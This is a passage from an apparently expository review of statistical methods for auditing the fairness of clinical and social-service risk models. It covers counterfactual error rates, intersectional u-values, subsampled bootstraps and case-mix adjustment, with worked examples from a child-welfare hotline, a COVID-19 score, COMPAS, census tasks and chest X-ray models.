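The treatment has changed as well. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports in its *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) that since 2023 families have been able to get in-home support, transportation and goods during an investigation, without waiting for the county to open a case. In the 2024–25 fiscal year, 1,759 families did so. If this help prevents repeat calls, the observed false positive rate will rise even though the model has not changed, while the counterfactual rate will stay the same. The meaning of "untreated" has also become less stable. According to the county's page, staff may also respond to a call with services, referrals or other support short of an investigation. An evaluator who counts all such families as untreated would be mixing several treatments into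 Y⁰, which is the failure of consistency that Boyer and colleagues warn about.

Much of the recent evidence about race concerns the tool's effect on decisions rather than its error rates. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, estimate that it reduced the gap in screening rates between Black and white families by 19%. Among calls with the same score, the gap fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 46%. They leave open whether families are better off. Answering that would require comparing families' outcomes with and without an investigation, and Y⁰ is only the outcome without one.

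## A hospital's COVID-19 risk score: comparing small overlapping groups

The hotline evaluation compared Black and white families. Adding a comparison of women and men can still miss a model that fails mainly for Black women, because both comparisons average the model's errors for Black women with its errors for other people. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" to make the related point that the discrimination Black women face is not simply racism plus sexism. Wastvedt and colleagues apply the idea to risk models by estimating cFPR and cFNR for every combination of the chosen characteristics. Each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups and makes them smaller, so the estimates become noisier.

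The example is a model that a large health system in the American Midwest used during the pandemic. The health system trained it on data from 1,469 adults to identify patients at high risk of intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. Staff consulted the scores when deciding whether to transfer a patient to one of the system's dedicated COVID-19 hospitals.

Wastvedt and colleagues evaluated the model on 3,519 adults who tested positive between October 2020 and December 2021. The treatment is the transfer, so "untreated" patients still received care in the hospital where they already were. The outcome is death or readmission within 30 days, which is related to but different from the severe disease the model was built to predict. The researchers counted patients as flagged if they scored above 0.15, as about a fifth did. They combined two age groups (54 and under, 55 and over) with three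 racial groups (white, Black, all others) to form six groups. The patients were 79% white, 14% Black and 7% other.

### An estimator that stays between 0 and 1

The estimators weight untransferred patients as in the hotline example, with wᵢ = 1/(1 − π̂ᵢ). Here the propensity score π̂ᵢ depends on the patient's covariates and group, and also on the model's prediction, because staff saw it. Summing over the untransferred patients in group g,

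cFPR(g) = Σ wᵢ Ŷᵢ (1 − Yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ (1 − Yᵢ)

cFNR(g) = Σ wᵢ (1 − Ŷᵢ) Yᵢ / Σ wᵢ Yᵢ

The researchers dropped 19 patients whose chance of transfer was above 70%, so nobody counts more than about 3.3 times.

In each formula the top line adds up some of the terms in the bottom line, and no term is negative, so the result must lie between 0 and 1. That was not true of the estimator they started from. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, had used the doubly robust φᵢ from the hotline section, which gives

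cFPR(g) = Σ Ŷᵢ (1 − φᵢ) / Σ (1 − φᵢ)

over everyone in the group, treated or not. The trouble is that φᵢ can be far above 1. Suppose that a small group has three flagged patients, each with a predicted risk of 0.5 and an 80% chance of transfer. The hospital transfers two of them, and each has a φ of 0.5. The third stays and is readmitted, so φ is 0.5 + (1/0.2) × 0.5 = 3. The three patients then account for an estimated four readmissions, which leaves minus one patient without the outcome. If the group also has five unflagged patients who had no chance of transfer and stayed well, the estimated cFPR is −1/4, or −25%. In a large group such extremes average out, but with many small groups they are a real nuisance.

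Wastvedt and colleagues' main estimator relies on the propensity model alone, so it is not doubly robust. They argue that this is reasonable in medicine because doctors decide on treatment from a known set of variables, while outcomes depend on biology that is harder to model. When they deliberately used a wrong propensity model in a simulation, the groups' estimated error rates were biased. The biases happened to cancel in the summary metrics, but they warn that this will not generally happen. They also provide doubly robust versions that stay within the range.

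### What equalizing the rates can involve

Mishler and colleagues needed error rates because their method is designed to change them. It randomly flips existing yes-or-no predictions, with probabilities that depend only on the person's group and the original prediction. An agency could therefore apply it to a commercial tool without access to the tool's inner workings. A standard optimization routine chooses the flipping probabilities that minimize errors while keeping the gaps in cFPR and cFNR between groups below a chosen limit.

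They tried it on COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The treatment was detention for more than three days after arrest, and Y⁰ was reoffending within two years if released. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the estimated rates changed as follows:

| | Black defendants, before | Black defendants, after | White defendants, before | White defendants, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
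| cFPR | 43% | 39% | 24% | 42% |
| cFNR | 30% | 36% | 53% | 41% |

The adjustment raised the overall error rate only from 36% to 39%, but most of the change in false positives was among white defendants. It relabeled a randomly chosen 23% of low-risk white defendants as high risk, and relabeled 9% of high-risk Black defendants as low risk. A court seems very unlikely to accept this. Mishler and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration and draw no strong conclusions about COMPAS, because they had only gender, age, prior crimes and the degree of the charge to account for who was detained.

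### Three ways to summarize fifteen gaps

Two groups have one gap in cFPR and one in cFNR. Six groups form 15 pairs, so they have 15 gaps of each kind. Wastvedt and colleagues take the absolute difference for every pair and summarize these differences by their average, maximum and variance. The table illustrates what each summary measures, using invented false negative rates for four groups, which form six pairs.

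| cFNR in the four groups | Average gap | Maximum gap | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 15%, 15%, 60% | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.061 |
| 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.015 |

The average and maximum are nearly the same for a model that fails one group and a model whose errors increase steadily from group to group, but the variance is four times as large for the first model.

All three summaries count each pair equally, whatever the size of the groups. In one of the researchers' simulations, the smallest of four groups contains 4% of the people and the others contain 32% each. Comparing along one characteristic at a time merges the smallest group with one eight times its size. If the smallest group has the highest cFNR and its rate rises by 36 points, the merged group's rate rises by only 4 points, but the average difference across all six pairs rises by 18. However, counting pairs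 equally also gives the least reliable estimate as much influence as the most reliable one.

### The u-value, step by step

Even a perfectly fair model will show some gaps in a finite sample. The u-value is meant to separate those gaps from ones that matter. Suppose eight patients, four in Group A and four in Group B, go untreated and are all readmitted. The model missed three in Group A and one in Group B, so the cFNRs are 0.75 and 0.25 and the gap is 0.50. The evaluator will tolerate a gap of 0.10.

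1. Reshuffle the group labels among the eight patients, leaving each patient's prediction, treatment and outcome alone. (With several characteristics, a patient's age and race labels move together.)
2. Recompute the gap. If the shuffle happens to put two of the missed patients in each group, both rates are 50% and the gap is 0.
3. Subtract the reshuffled gap from the observed one, which gives 0.50.
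4. Check whether the result is greater than the tolerance of 0.10. It is, so this reshuffle counts.

The u-value is the share of reshuffles that count. Here there are only 70 ways to deal out the labels, so it can be worked out exactly:

| Missed patients in the two groups | Ways | Reshuffled gap | Observed minus reshuffled | Above 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in each | 36 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
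| Three in one, one in the other | 32 | 0.50 | 0 | No |
| Four in one, none in the other | 2 | 1.00 | −0.50 | No |

The u-value is 36/70, or 0.51. With 40 patients in each group and the same error rates, it would be almost 1. Real datasets have too many possible reshuffles to list, so the software samples them at random.

The null hypothesis is that the model's unfairness exceeds the tolerance, so a low u-value, for instance below 0.05, is evidence that the unfairness is within it. Most tests instead assume a fair model and calculate how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. In the example, that happens in 34 of the 70 reshuffles, so the gap is far from statistically significant. A hospital could present this result as proof of fairness when it only reflects a lack of data. Wastvedt and colleagues reversed the hypothesis to discourage such "ethics washing".

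The reversal gives less protection than it seems to. A reshuffled gap is never negative, so if the observed gap is 0.10 or less, no reshuffle can count toward the u-value, which is then 0 however small the sample. If the model had missed two of the four patients in each group, the u-value would have cleared it with only eight patients. If the true miss rates were 75% and 25%, two groups of four would still have equal observed miss rates by luck about 9% of the time. An evaluator should therefore always report a u-value with an interval showing how uncertain the gap is.

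### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Analysts usually compute such an interval with the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recompute the metric. They repeat this many times, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty.

The bootstrap fails for a model that is close to fair. The summaries use absolute differences, so they can't go below zero, which is the value for a fair model. If the true gap is zero but the data show a gap of 4 points by chance, the bootstrap treats 4 points as the true gap, and its samples scatter around 4 instead of 0. More data do not fix this, because the chance gap and the scatter shrink at the same rate.

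Wastvedt and colleagues address this by drawing smaller samples, here about 1,030 of the 3,500 patients. Smaller samples are noisier, so a chance gap of 4 points matters less relative to the noise, and the samples behave more as they would if the true gap were zero. They then scale the spread back down to suit the full dataset. In simulations of a nearly fair model, only one of the three types of interval they built this way had close to the intended coverage at the smaller sample sizes. Their estimates of unfairness were also too high in small samples, because taking absolute values turns noise in either direction into a gap.

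### What the evaluation found

With a tolerance of 0.1, the model did not pass the test on the average or the maximum, because their u-values were large. It passed on the variance, but this means little because variance is measured in squared units, which makes 0.1 a very lenient tolerance. If five of the six groups had identical error rates, the sixth would have to differ from them by about 65 percentage points before the variance reached 0.1.

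Most of the unfairness came from differences between older and younger patients, with some differences by race within each age group. The age gap is hard to interpret because older patients may be at higher risk. As with COMPAS, even a well-calibrated score tends to produce a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate in a higher-risk group. The metric cannot show whether this is unfair, because that depends on what happens to patients who are flagged.

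The researchers could not calculate an interval for the cFNR of younger Black patients. Their bootstrap drew patients separately within each combination of group, prediction and outcome, and this group had too few patients in the relevant combinations for the samples to differ. If a combination contains only one patient, for example, every sample contains that same patient. The summary metrics still had intervals because the other groups varied. Someone who read only the summaries would not know that the data provided almost no information about how often the model missed younger Black patients at risk.

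Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object on similar grounds to the common practice of comparing a single estimate with a fixed threshold, which treats small groups the same as large ones. For small intersectional groups, they propose Bayesian intervals that are calibrated for any sample size. These intervals accurately show how uncertain the estimate for a small group is, but they do not add data.

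### Borrowing information for the smallest groups

The category "all other races" also bothered the researchers, since it combined Asian and American Indian patients, among others, whose experiences differ widely. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, try to separate them by using more of the data for each estimate. They begin by rewriting a group's error rate in terms of everyone's:

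cFNR(g) = cFNR × P(G = g | Y⁰ = 1, Ŷ = 0) / P(G = g | Y⁰ = 1)

The fraction is the group's share of missed patients divided by its share of all patients who would have the outcome without treatment. If the overall cFNR is 30%, and a group makes up 5% of these patients but 8% of those the model missed, its cFNR is 30% × 8/5 = 48%.

The overall rate is fairly stable because it uses data from every group. To estimate the two shares, the researchers replace counts of rare events with predicted risks. They fit one outcome model to untreated patients from all groups and use it to predict every patient's risk. The group's share of missed patients is its share of the total predicted risk among unflagged patients. To estimate its share of all patients at risk, they count each patient partly toward every group, according to the probability that someone with the same covariates belongs to that group.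 Estimating this probability doesn't require outcomes or predictions, so the hospital's records on other patients can help.

Pooling the groups requires the further assumption that Y⁰ is independent of group membership among patients with the same covariates. This is a strong assumption for a fairness evaluation. If the risk score uses only those same covariates, any gap the method finds must come from differences in the groups' covariates. The method could not then detect that the model underestimates risk for American Indian patients compared with white patients who have identical records, which is one of the things an evaluator would most want to know. Violating the assumption did little harm in the researchers' simulations, but the problem remains if an important cause of illness is missing from the records.

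They applied the method to 3,649 patients of the same health system, now in five racial and ethnic groups. For the cFNR, they found:

| Group | Share of patients | Result of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| White | 74.1% | Slightly narrower interval than before |
| Black or African American | 13.9% | Much narrower interval than before |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6.3% | Estimate differs substantially from the earlier method's |
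| Asian | 4.2% | Estimate differs substantially from the earlier method's |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.5% | More plausible estimate, but an interval from 0 to 1 |

The improvement for Black patients is impressive, given that the data included only 11 Black patients whom the model had missed. There were about 55 American Indian patients, and the earlier method estimated that the model missed all of those at risk. The new estimate is more believable, but its interval runs from 0 to 1, which includes every possible value.

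The outside records covered 8,449 additional patients but contributed little. The researchers chose how much weight to give these records based on how well each mixture predicted group membership. The weight was 0.004, so almost all the gain came from pooling the groups. The study did not divide patients by age, so the cFNR for younger Black patients remains unknown.

### When treatment continues over time

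Wastvedt and colleagues treat transfer as a single yes-or-no event, but a transfer happens on a particular day. A patient who dies on the second day, before a transfer planned for the third, is recorded as untreated. Such early deaths can make the untreated patients look sicker than they were. The problem is greater for treatments that patients start, stop or wait months for.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, handle this by defining a treatment strategy over time, such as "never treated", and evaluating predictions as if everyone had followed it. They stop following each person who departs from the strategy, which is called artificial censoring, and give more weight to those who remain so that they also represent similar people who were censored. For example, a patient who stayed untreated through three successive periods, with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5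 of doing so, had a 0.36 chance of staying untreated throughout and therefore counts 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times.

The weights must use up-to-date covariates, because a patient's condition changes and doctors respond to it. Exchangeability and positivity must therefore hold at every visit, and the records must show when each treatment began and ended. Boyer and colleagues also extend their performance measures to treatments that vary over time, and Keogh and van Geloven cover time-to-event outcomes.

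They applied their method to data on 43,190 people who joined the US liver transplant waiting list between 2014 and 2019. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. One model predicted the risk if the person received a transplant now, which averaged 11.7%, and another predicted the risk if the person never received one, which averaged 54.1%. The table compares the weighted evaluation with the simpler approach, which scores each prediction only on people who followed the strategy.

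| | No transplant, weighted | No transplant, followers only | Transplant, weighted | Transplant, followers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed events divided by predicted events | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| AUROC at three years | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Scaled Brier score | 66.8% | 18.2% | 12.0% | 0.5% |

The models rank people's risk without a transplant fairly well, but they are barely better than chance at ranking risk after one. The evaluation method makes little difference to either conclusion, but it greatly affects the scaled Brier score, which is the reduction in squared error compared with giving everyone the average risk. The weighted figure of 66.8% is suspect because a calibrated model's score cannot exceed 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 56% here. The transplant model's 12.0% is also slightly over its limit of 10%. Unstable weights may be responsible.

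The better evidence for the method comes from simulations, where Keogh and van Geloven knew the correct answer. In one simulation, the ratio of observed to predicted events without treatment should have been 1. The weighted estimate was 1.00, while scoring only the people who stayed untreated gave about 1.15, which wrongly suggested that the model underestimated risk. When the researchers deliberately violated the weighted method's assumptions, it was still less biased than the simpler approach in 58 of 64 comparisons.

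Keogh and van Geloven did not compare groups. An evaluator could apply the same weights within each group, but following a strategy over time quickly reduces the usable data. The transplant evaluation began with 49,966 records, many of them from the same people at different dates, and had only 777 events after censoring. Black candidates made up 7.8% of the records, so if events were spread evenly across records, they would account for about 60 of the 777, before any division by age or sex.

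## Health prediction models: giving every group the same mix of patients

Even an evaluator who knew every patient's Y⁰ could find large gaps in error rates that come from no fault in the model. Suppose that low-risk patients have a 10% chance of the outcome, that high-risk patients have a 50% chance, and that nobody can predict better than that. A model flags the high-risk patients. They make up half of Group A but only a fifth of Group B, so 100 patients from each group look like this:

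| | Group A, outcome | Group A, no outcome | Group B, outcome | Group B, no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (high-risk) | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged (low-risk) | 5 | 45 | 8 | 72 |

The true positive rate is 83% in Group A (25 of 30) and 56% in Group B (10 of 18). The false positive rates are 36% (25 of 70) and 12% (10 of 82). The model gives patients with the same risk the same prediction, whichever group they belong to. The rates differ because Group B has more low-risk patients, and the model misses the few of them who fall ill.

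Case-mix adjustment reweights Group B to match Group A's mix of high-risk and low-risk patients. Each high-risk patient in Group B counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each low-risk patient counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. Group B's four numbers become 25, 25, 5 and 45, the same as Group A's, so both gaps disappear.

Pfohl and colleagues show that such gaps are to be expected even from "Bayes-optimal" models, which give each person the true probability of the outcome given the information the model uses. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance under any of the group differences they consider, though two groups can still happen to match on a particular metric. More data or a better algorithm would not close these gaps, since the model is already as good as it can be. Economists and legal scholars call a version of this problem infra-marginality. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in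 Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank that lends to everyone at least 90% likely to repay. If the white applicants above that line are 95% likely to repay and the Black applicants above it are 99% likely, the repayment rates wrongly suggest that the bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard.

### The weights and what they test

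Let V be the control variable, which may be one covariate or many. To give Group B the mix of Group A, the analyst weights each patient in Group B by

w(v) = P(V = v | G = A) / P(V = v | G = B)

By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to P(G = A | V = v) / P(G = B | V = v), so the analyst only needs a model that predicts a patient's group from V. Like the hotline's weights, this ratio can be enormous. This can happen for any kind of patient who is common in Group A and almost absent from Group B.

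Pfohl and colleagues avoid this by weighting the whole population to resemble each group in turn. Their weights are proportional to P(G = g | V = v), which can't exceed 1. They then calculate

T(g) = performance in group g − performance in the weighted population

In the example, 20 of the 70 high-risk patients belong to Group B, so each high-risk patient gets a weight of 2/7. Group B also has 80 of the 130 low-risk patients, so each low-risk patient gets a weight of 8/13. The weighted population then contains 20 high-risk and 80 low-risk patients, its true positive rate is 56%, and T(B) is zero. Because the population includes the group itself, T understates how far a large group differs from everyone else.

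Testing whether T is zero amounts to testing whether the model's score R and the outcome Y are independent of group G given V, meaning that among patients with the same V, group membership carries no further information about score or outcome. When V is the covariates X and the model uses nothing else, patients with the same X always have the same score, so the test is whether they also have the same risk in every group. When V is the score, the test is whether patients with the same score have the same risk in every group. A nonzero T is evidence against independence, but a T of zero is weaker evidence for it, because a model can do worse for some kinds of patient in a group and better for others, and these differences can cancel out.

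### Splitting a gap into mix and risk

The weighting approach builds on Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They wanted to know why a model gets worse when people use it somewhere new, but their method works equally well for two groups of patients. It compares the groups on a "shared" distribution, made up of the kinds of people common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of covariates x in the two groups, the shared distribution is proportional to

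p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is small wherever either group has few people. The performance gap then splits into three parts: moving from the first group's mix to the shared mix, switching from the first group's outcomes to the second's while the mix stays put, and moving from the shared mix to the second group's.

In the worked example, the model is wrong about 30% of Group A and 18% of Group B. On the shared distribution, in which 32% of patients are high-risk, the error rate is 23% for both groups. The 12-point gap therefore comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of patients, and none of it comes from differing risk. Group A's departure from the shared mix accounts for 7 points, and Group B's accounts for the other 5.

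Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data after creating the problems themselves. A model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to the middle part. This was correct, because the researchers had withheld education from the model and people in Maryland have more of it. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Another model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, did badly on the general population because the mix of people was different. Training on all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely had too many young people, reweighting it was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. The split can therefore help a developer choose between reweighting data, adding covariates and collecting new data.

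*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same distinction to search for subgroups. It tests whether a change in the mix of patients, or a change in risk among patients with the same covariates, has made performance unacceptably worse in any reasonably large subgroup.

### Which differences the adjustment can explain

Whether weighting removes a gap depends on how the groups differ and on the choice of V. Pfohl and colleagues consider using the covariates, the outcome or the score as V. They also distinguish prognosis, where covariates such as age and smoking help cause a later outcome, from diagnosis, where a disease causes covariates such as symptoms.

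| Setting | What differs between groups | What removes the gap if the model ignores group | What removes it if the model uses group and is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (prognosis) | The mix of covariates | The covariates (also the score, if the model is optimal) | The covariates or the score |
| Outcome shift (prognosis) | Risk among people with the same covariates | None of the three | The score |
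| Label shift (diagnosis) | How common the disease is | The outcome | The score |
| Presentation shift (diagnosis) | How the disease shows in the covariates | None of the three | The score |

The worked example is a covariate shift. To add an outcome shift, suppose that the patients in Group B who look low-risk have a 20% chance of the outcome instead of 10%, because their records are missing some diagnoses. Group B's true positive rate is then 38% (10 of 26). Giving Group B the same mix of patients as Group A raises this to 71% (25 of 35), compared with 83% in Group A. The gap shrinks from 45 points to 12, and the recorded mix can't explain the remaining 12 points.

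Unequal treatment, as at the hotline, can also produce an outcome shift. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* addresses this by estimating Y⁰ for each patient, then comparing the average estimate with the predicted risk in each subgroup. An evaluator could do the same before adjusting for case mix.

Label shift can produce the same conflict between calibration and equal error rates that arose over COMPAS. Suppose a blood test is positive for 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, but half of Group A has the disease and only a tenth of Group B does. A positive result means an 89% chance of disease in Group A and a 47% chance in Group B. A model that ignores group must give everyone who tests positive the same score. If the groups are equally large, that score would be 77%, which is too low for Group A and too high for Group B.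 Adding the group label corrects the scores. But with a threshold of 50%, the model then flags every positive result in Group A and none in Group B, so the true positive rate stays at 80% in Group A and falls from 80% to zero in Group B.

Adjusting for the score works throughout the last column, but Pfohl and colleagues warn that a poor model can also pass this check. If the model in the first example gave every patient in Group B the group's average risk of 18%, its scores would be calibrated but would not show which patients in the group were at higher risk.

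The distinction between prognosis and diagnosis also matters when a model moves between hospitals. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that a new case mix should change a prognostic model's AUROC but not its calibration, and a diagnostic model's calibration but not its AUROC. In 1,170 validation studies of heart disease models, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits the theory, although only 16 of the studies tested diagnostic models and the data had nothing on calibration. For a fairness evaluation, this implies that a difference in AUROC between groups is a poor reason to suspect a prognostic model, while a difference in calibration is worth investigating.

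It also means evaluators should be careful with metrics they call "prevalence-independent". *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used software to find subgroups in which a model for detecting enlarged hearts did unusually well or badly. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, which the paper says may partly reflect how common the condition was. It treats the differences in true positive rate (10% to 98%) and AUROC (0.67 to 0.89) as unaffected by prevalence. That is true under label shift, but in the worked example the true positive rates differ by 27 points purely because the groups have different mixes of patients. One subgroup in the paper had true and false positive rates of 98%. Even a perfectly good model would produce similar rates in a subgroup made up almost entirely of high-risk patients.

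### When the records leave people out

So far the records have represented the population. Suppose that people who fall ill are more likely to disappear from a hospital's records, perhaps because they lose their insurance, and that this happens more in one group. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 80% of people without the outcome in each group, but 50% of people with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. Patients whose true risk is 50% then appear to have a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second.

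A model trained on these records will learn the wrong figures but will appear well calibrated when evaluated on the same records. No choice of V helps, because the missing people are absent from the weighted data too. The evaluator needs outside information, or an explicit assumption, about who is absent.

Other kinds of selection do less damage. If absence from the data depends only on the covariates and the group, an optimal model that uses both will still predict correctly for the full population, though its average error rates may change with the mix of patients. If absence depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong, but a given score can still correspond to the same risk in each group. In another simulation, the data include 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it, so a true risk of 50% appears as 67% in both groups.

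### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues checked their theory on simulated data with two groups and a single covariate. For each setting, they trained models on 50,000 people and tested them on 20,000. They measured log loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions), AUROC, true positive rate, specificity, precision and net benefit, which weighs true positives against false ones. The results generally matched the table above. Adjusting for the covariate removed the differences in log loss under covariate shift, while adjusting for the outcome removed them only under label shift with a model that ignored group.

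Including each person's group as a model input improved log loss except under covariate shift or when the covariate already revealed the group. This improvement did not necessarily make predictions more equal across groups. In the simulated label shift, 50% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease. The published equations imply that, at a threshold of 0.5, the best model without the group label detects 72% of cases in both groups, while the best model with the label detects 84% in one group and 46% in the other.

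The real data came from a US Census Bureau survey of Californians. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other was to predict whether a low-income person had public health insurance.

| Group | People, income task | Earned over $50,000 | People, insurance task | Had public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 412,572 | 50% | 236,842 | 30% |
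| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20% | 317,534 | 39% |
| Asian | 151,163 | 45% | 104,642 | 29% |
| Black | 40,764 | 33% | 41,090 | 51% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37% | 20,734 | 32% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30% | 8,590 | 40% |

For income, the covariates explained much of the difference in performance, and adding race and ethnicity to the model helped only a little. For insurance, the covariates generally did not explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded covariates, such as age, schooling and income, evidently had different chances of being insured depending on their group. Nobody knows the true causal structure of these data, so the experiment can't confirm the theory as the simulations can. But it shows that two tasks from the same survey can produce opposite results, so an evaluator can't assume that case mix explains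 the differences.

Without the group label, the income model's scores did not mean the same for the smallest group, "Other", as for everyone else. Adding the label did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model fitted the "Other" group badly because that group made up less than 1% of the data.

### Chest X-rays

Neural networks that read chest X-rays provide a test closer to clinical practice than the census tasks. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that such models wrongly labeled sick patients as healthy more often in under-served groups. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) re-examined this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, using two public datasets,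 CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. In both, Black patients were younger on average than white patients. The researchers resampled the test scans to balance the racial groups and even out age and disease prevalence across them.

| | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients labeled "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Sick patients labeled "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
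| Cases of fluid around the lungs detected, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Cases of fluid around the lungs detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

The gap in underdiagnosis nearly disappeared. Prevalence alone can't change a rate calculated only among sick patients, so the improvement probably came from matching ages or the mix of conditions. The gap in detecting fluid did not change, so age and prevalence do not explain it. Glocker and colleagues point out that in most of these differences, the group with more errors of one kind has fewer of the other. On the original CheXpert scans, for instance, the model also raised fewer false alarms about fluid for Black patients (16%, compared with 21% for white patients), though this does not help patients whose illness it missed.

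Adjusting for the whole image would not resolve the question. Neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, so the weights P(G = g | V) would be close to 1 for the group's own members and close to 0 for everyone else. The weighted population would then be the group itself, and T would be about zero however bad the model was. Pfohl and colleagues call this subgroup separability, and observe that the covariates always appear to explain the gap when groups are separable.

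### Adjusting away disadvantage

Jung and colleagues use the term included-variable bias for adjustment that hides an unjust disparity, and illustrate it with the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. An analyst who compared only employees with the same education would have found a smaller racial disparity, even though the case was about the diploma rule.

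Adjusting for patient mix can also hide real disparities in medicine. Suppose that Group A has more high-risk patients because poor access to care left their illnesses untreated. The model looks even-handed when Group A is compared with a hypothetical Group B that has the same mix of patients. But it still flags 36% of the people in Group A who would have stayed well, three times the rate in the actual Group B, and if a flag leads to an unpleasant procedure, Group A bears more of that burden. The model also misses 44% of the people in Group B who fall ill.

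This objection is right when disadvantage gives groups different covariates, but not when it makes the same covariates mean different things. In the example with missing diagnoses, adjusting for recorded risk left a 12-point gap, which would warn an evaluator of the problem. The evaluator could easily lose that warning, though. If the missing diagnoses belong to uninsured patients, who are in both groups but more common in Group B, adding insurance status to V will remove those 12 points too.

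Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting adjusted results together with the ordinary ones and choosing V from knowledge of how the data came about. In an earlier version of the work, *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models* (2023), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues also warned that an inappropriate V can mislead. Pfohl and colleagues do not claim that adjustment can show a model to be fair. They limit their conclusions to cases where predicting accurately for every group serves fairness, and they leave open when controlling for unequal outcomes is justified.

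I find no fault with this as a matter of statistics, but it leaves the evaluator without a rule for choosing V.

 Two people could agree about every cause in the data and still disagree about whether to adjust for income.

Health disparities researchers have such a rule. *The Target Study* (2022) compares groups after balancing them only on "allowable" covariates, whose unequal distribution does not itself lead to inequitable outcomes. Clinical need, for example, is allowable when the question is who receives treatment. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) argues that prior illness may not be allowable when the question is how patients fare, because Black patients face more barriers to care and so arrive with more chronic conditions. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) allows only age and sex in its application, because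 adjusting for income, for example, would leave income-related disparities in place.

Comparing groups without adjusting for their differences can also hide a disparity. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* gives the example of high blood pressure, which younger adults are more likely to have under control. Black participants are often younger than white participants, so a comparison that ignores age can hide the barriers Black participants face. By this reasoning, matching the X-ray patients on age seems defensible. But if Black patients need chest X-rays earlier in life because they fall ill earlier, their age at the time of the X-ray is also partly a result of disadvantage.

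Jung and colleagues propose adjusting for risk alone. They studied 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, used all the recorded information to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, and compared search rates among people with the same estimated chance. The racial disparities were substantially larger than in a standard regression that controlled for every covariate. Under this method, a covariate unrelated to carrying a weapon can't hide a disparity, because it doesn't affect the estimated risk. An evaluator of a health model could do something similar, but would need a separate, accurate risk estimate, since the score under evaluation may itself be flawed.

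A gap that shrinks after adjustment can also help identify its cause. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* describes a comparison of Black and white patients after emergency surgery, in which adjusting for the hospital as well as patient characteristics substantially reduced the disparity. The conclusion was that hospitals were an important source of the disparity and that improving them might be critical. An evaluator of a risk model can similarly report the gap without adjustment, then adjusted for age and sex, and then also for prior diagnoses and insurance. If the gap disappears only at the last step, unequal access to care is the most likely place to look for the cause.

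## A glaucoma surgery model: doing without a treatment variable

Unlike case-mix adjustment, counterfactual error rates require a record of who received which treatment, which many clinical datasets lack. Souligne and Subbian built their Fairlogue toolkit, released in April 2026, partly to remove that requirement and partly to make intersectional audits practical for clinical model developers who are not fairness specialists.

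The toolkit has three components. The first combines protected attributes into groups such as Black women and computes the observed gaps in flagging rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. The second translates Wastvedt and colleagues' treatment-based method from R into Python. The third drops the treatment variable and works with any model compatible with scikit-learn, a standard Python library.

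### The test case

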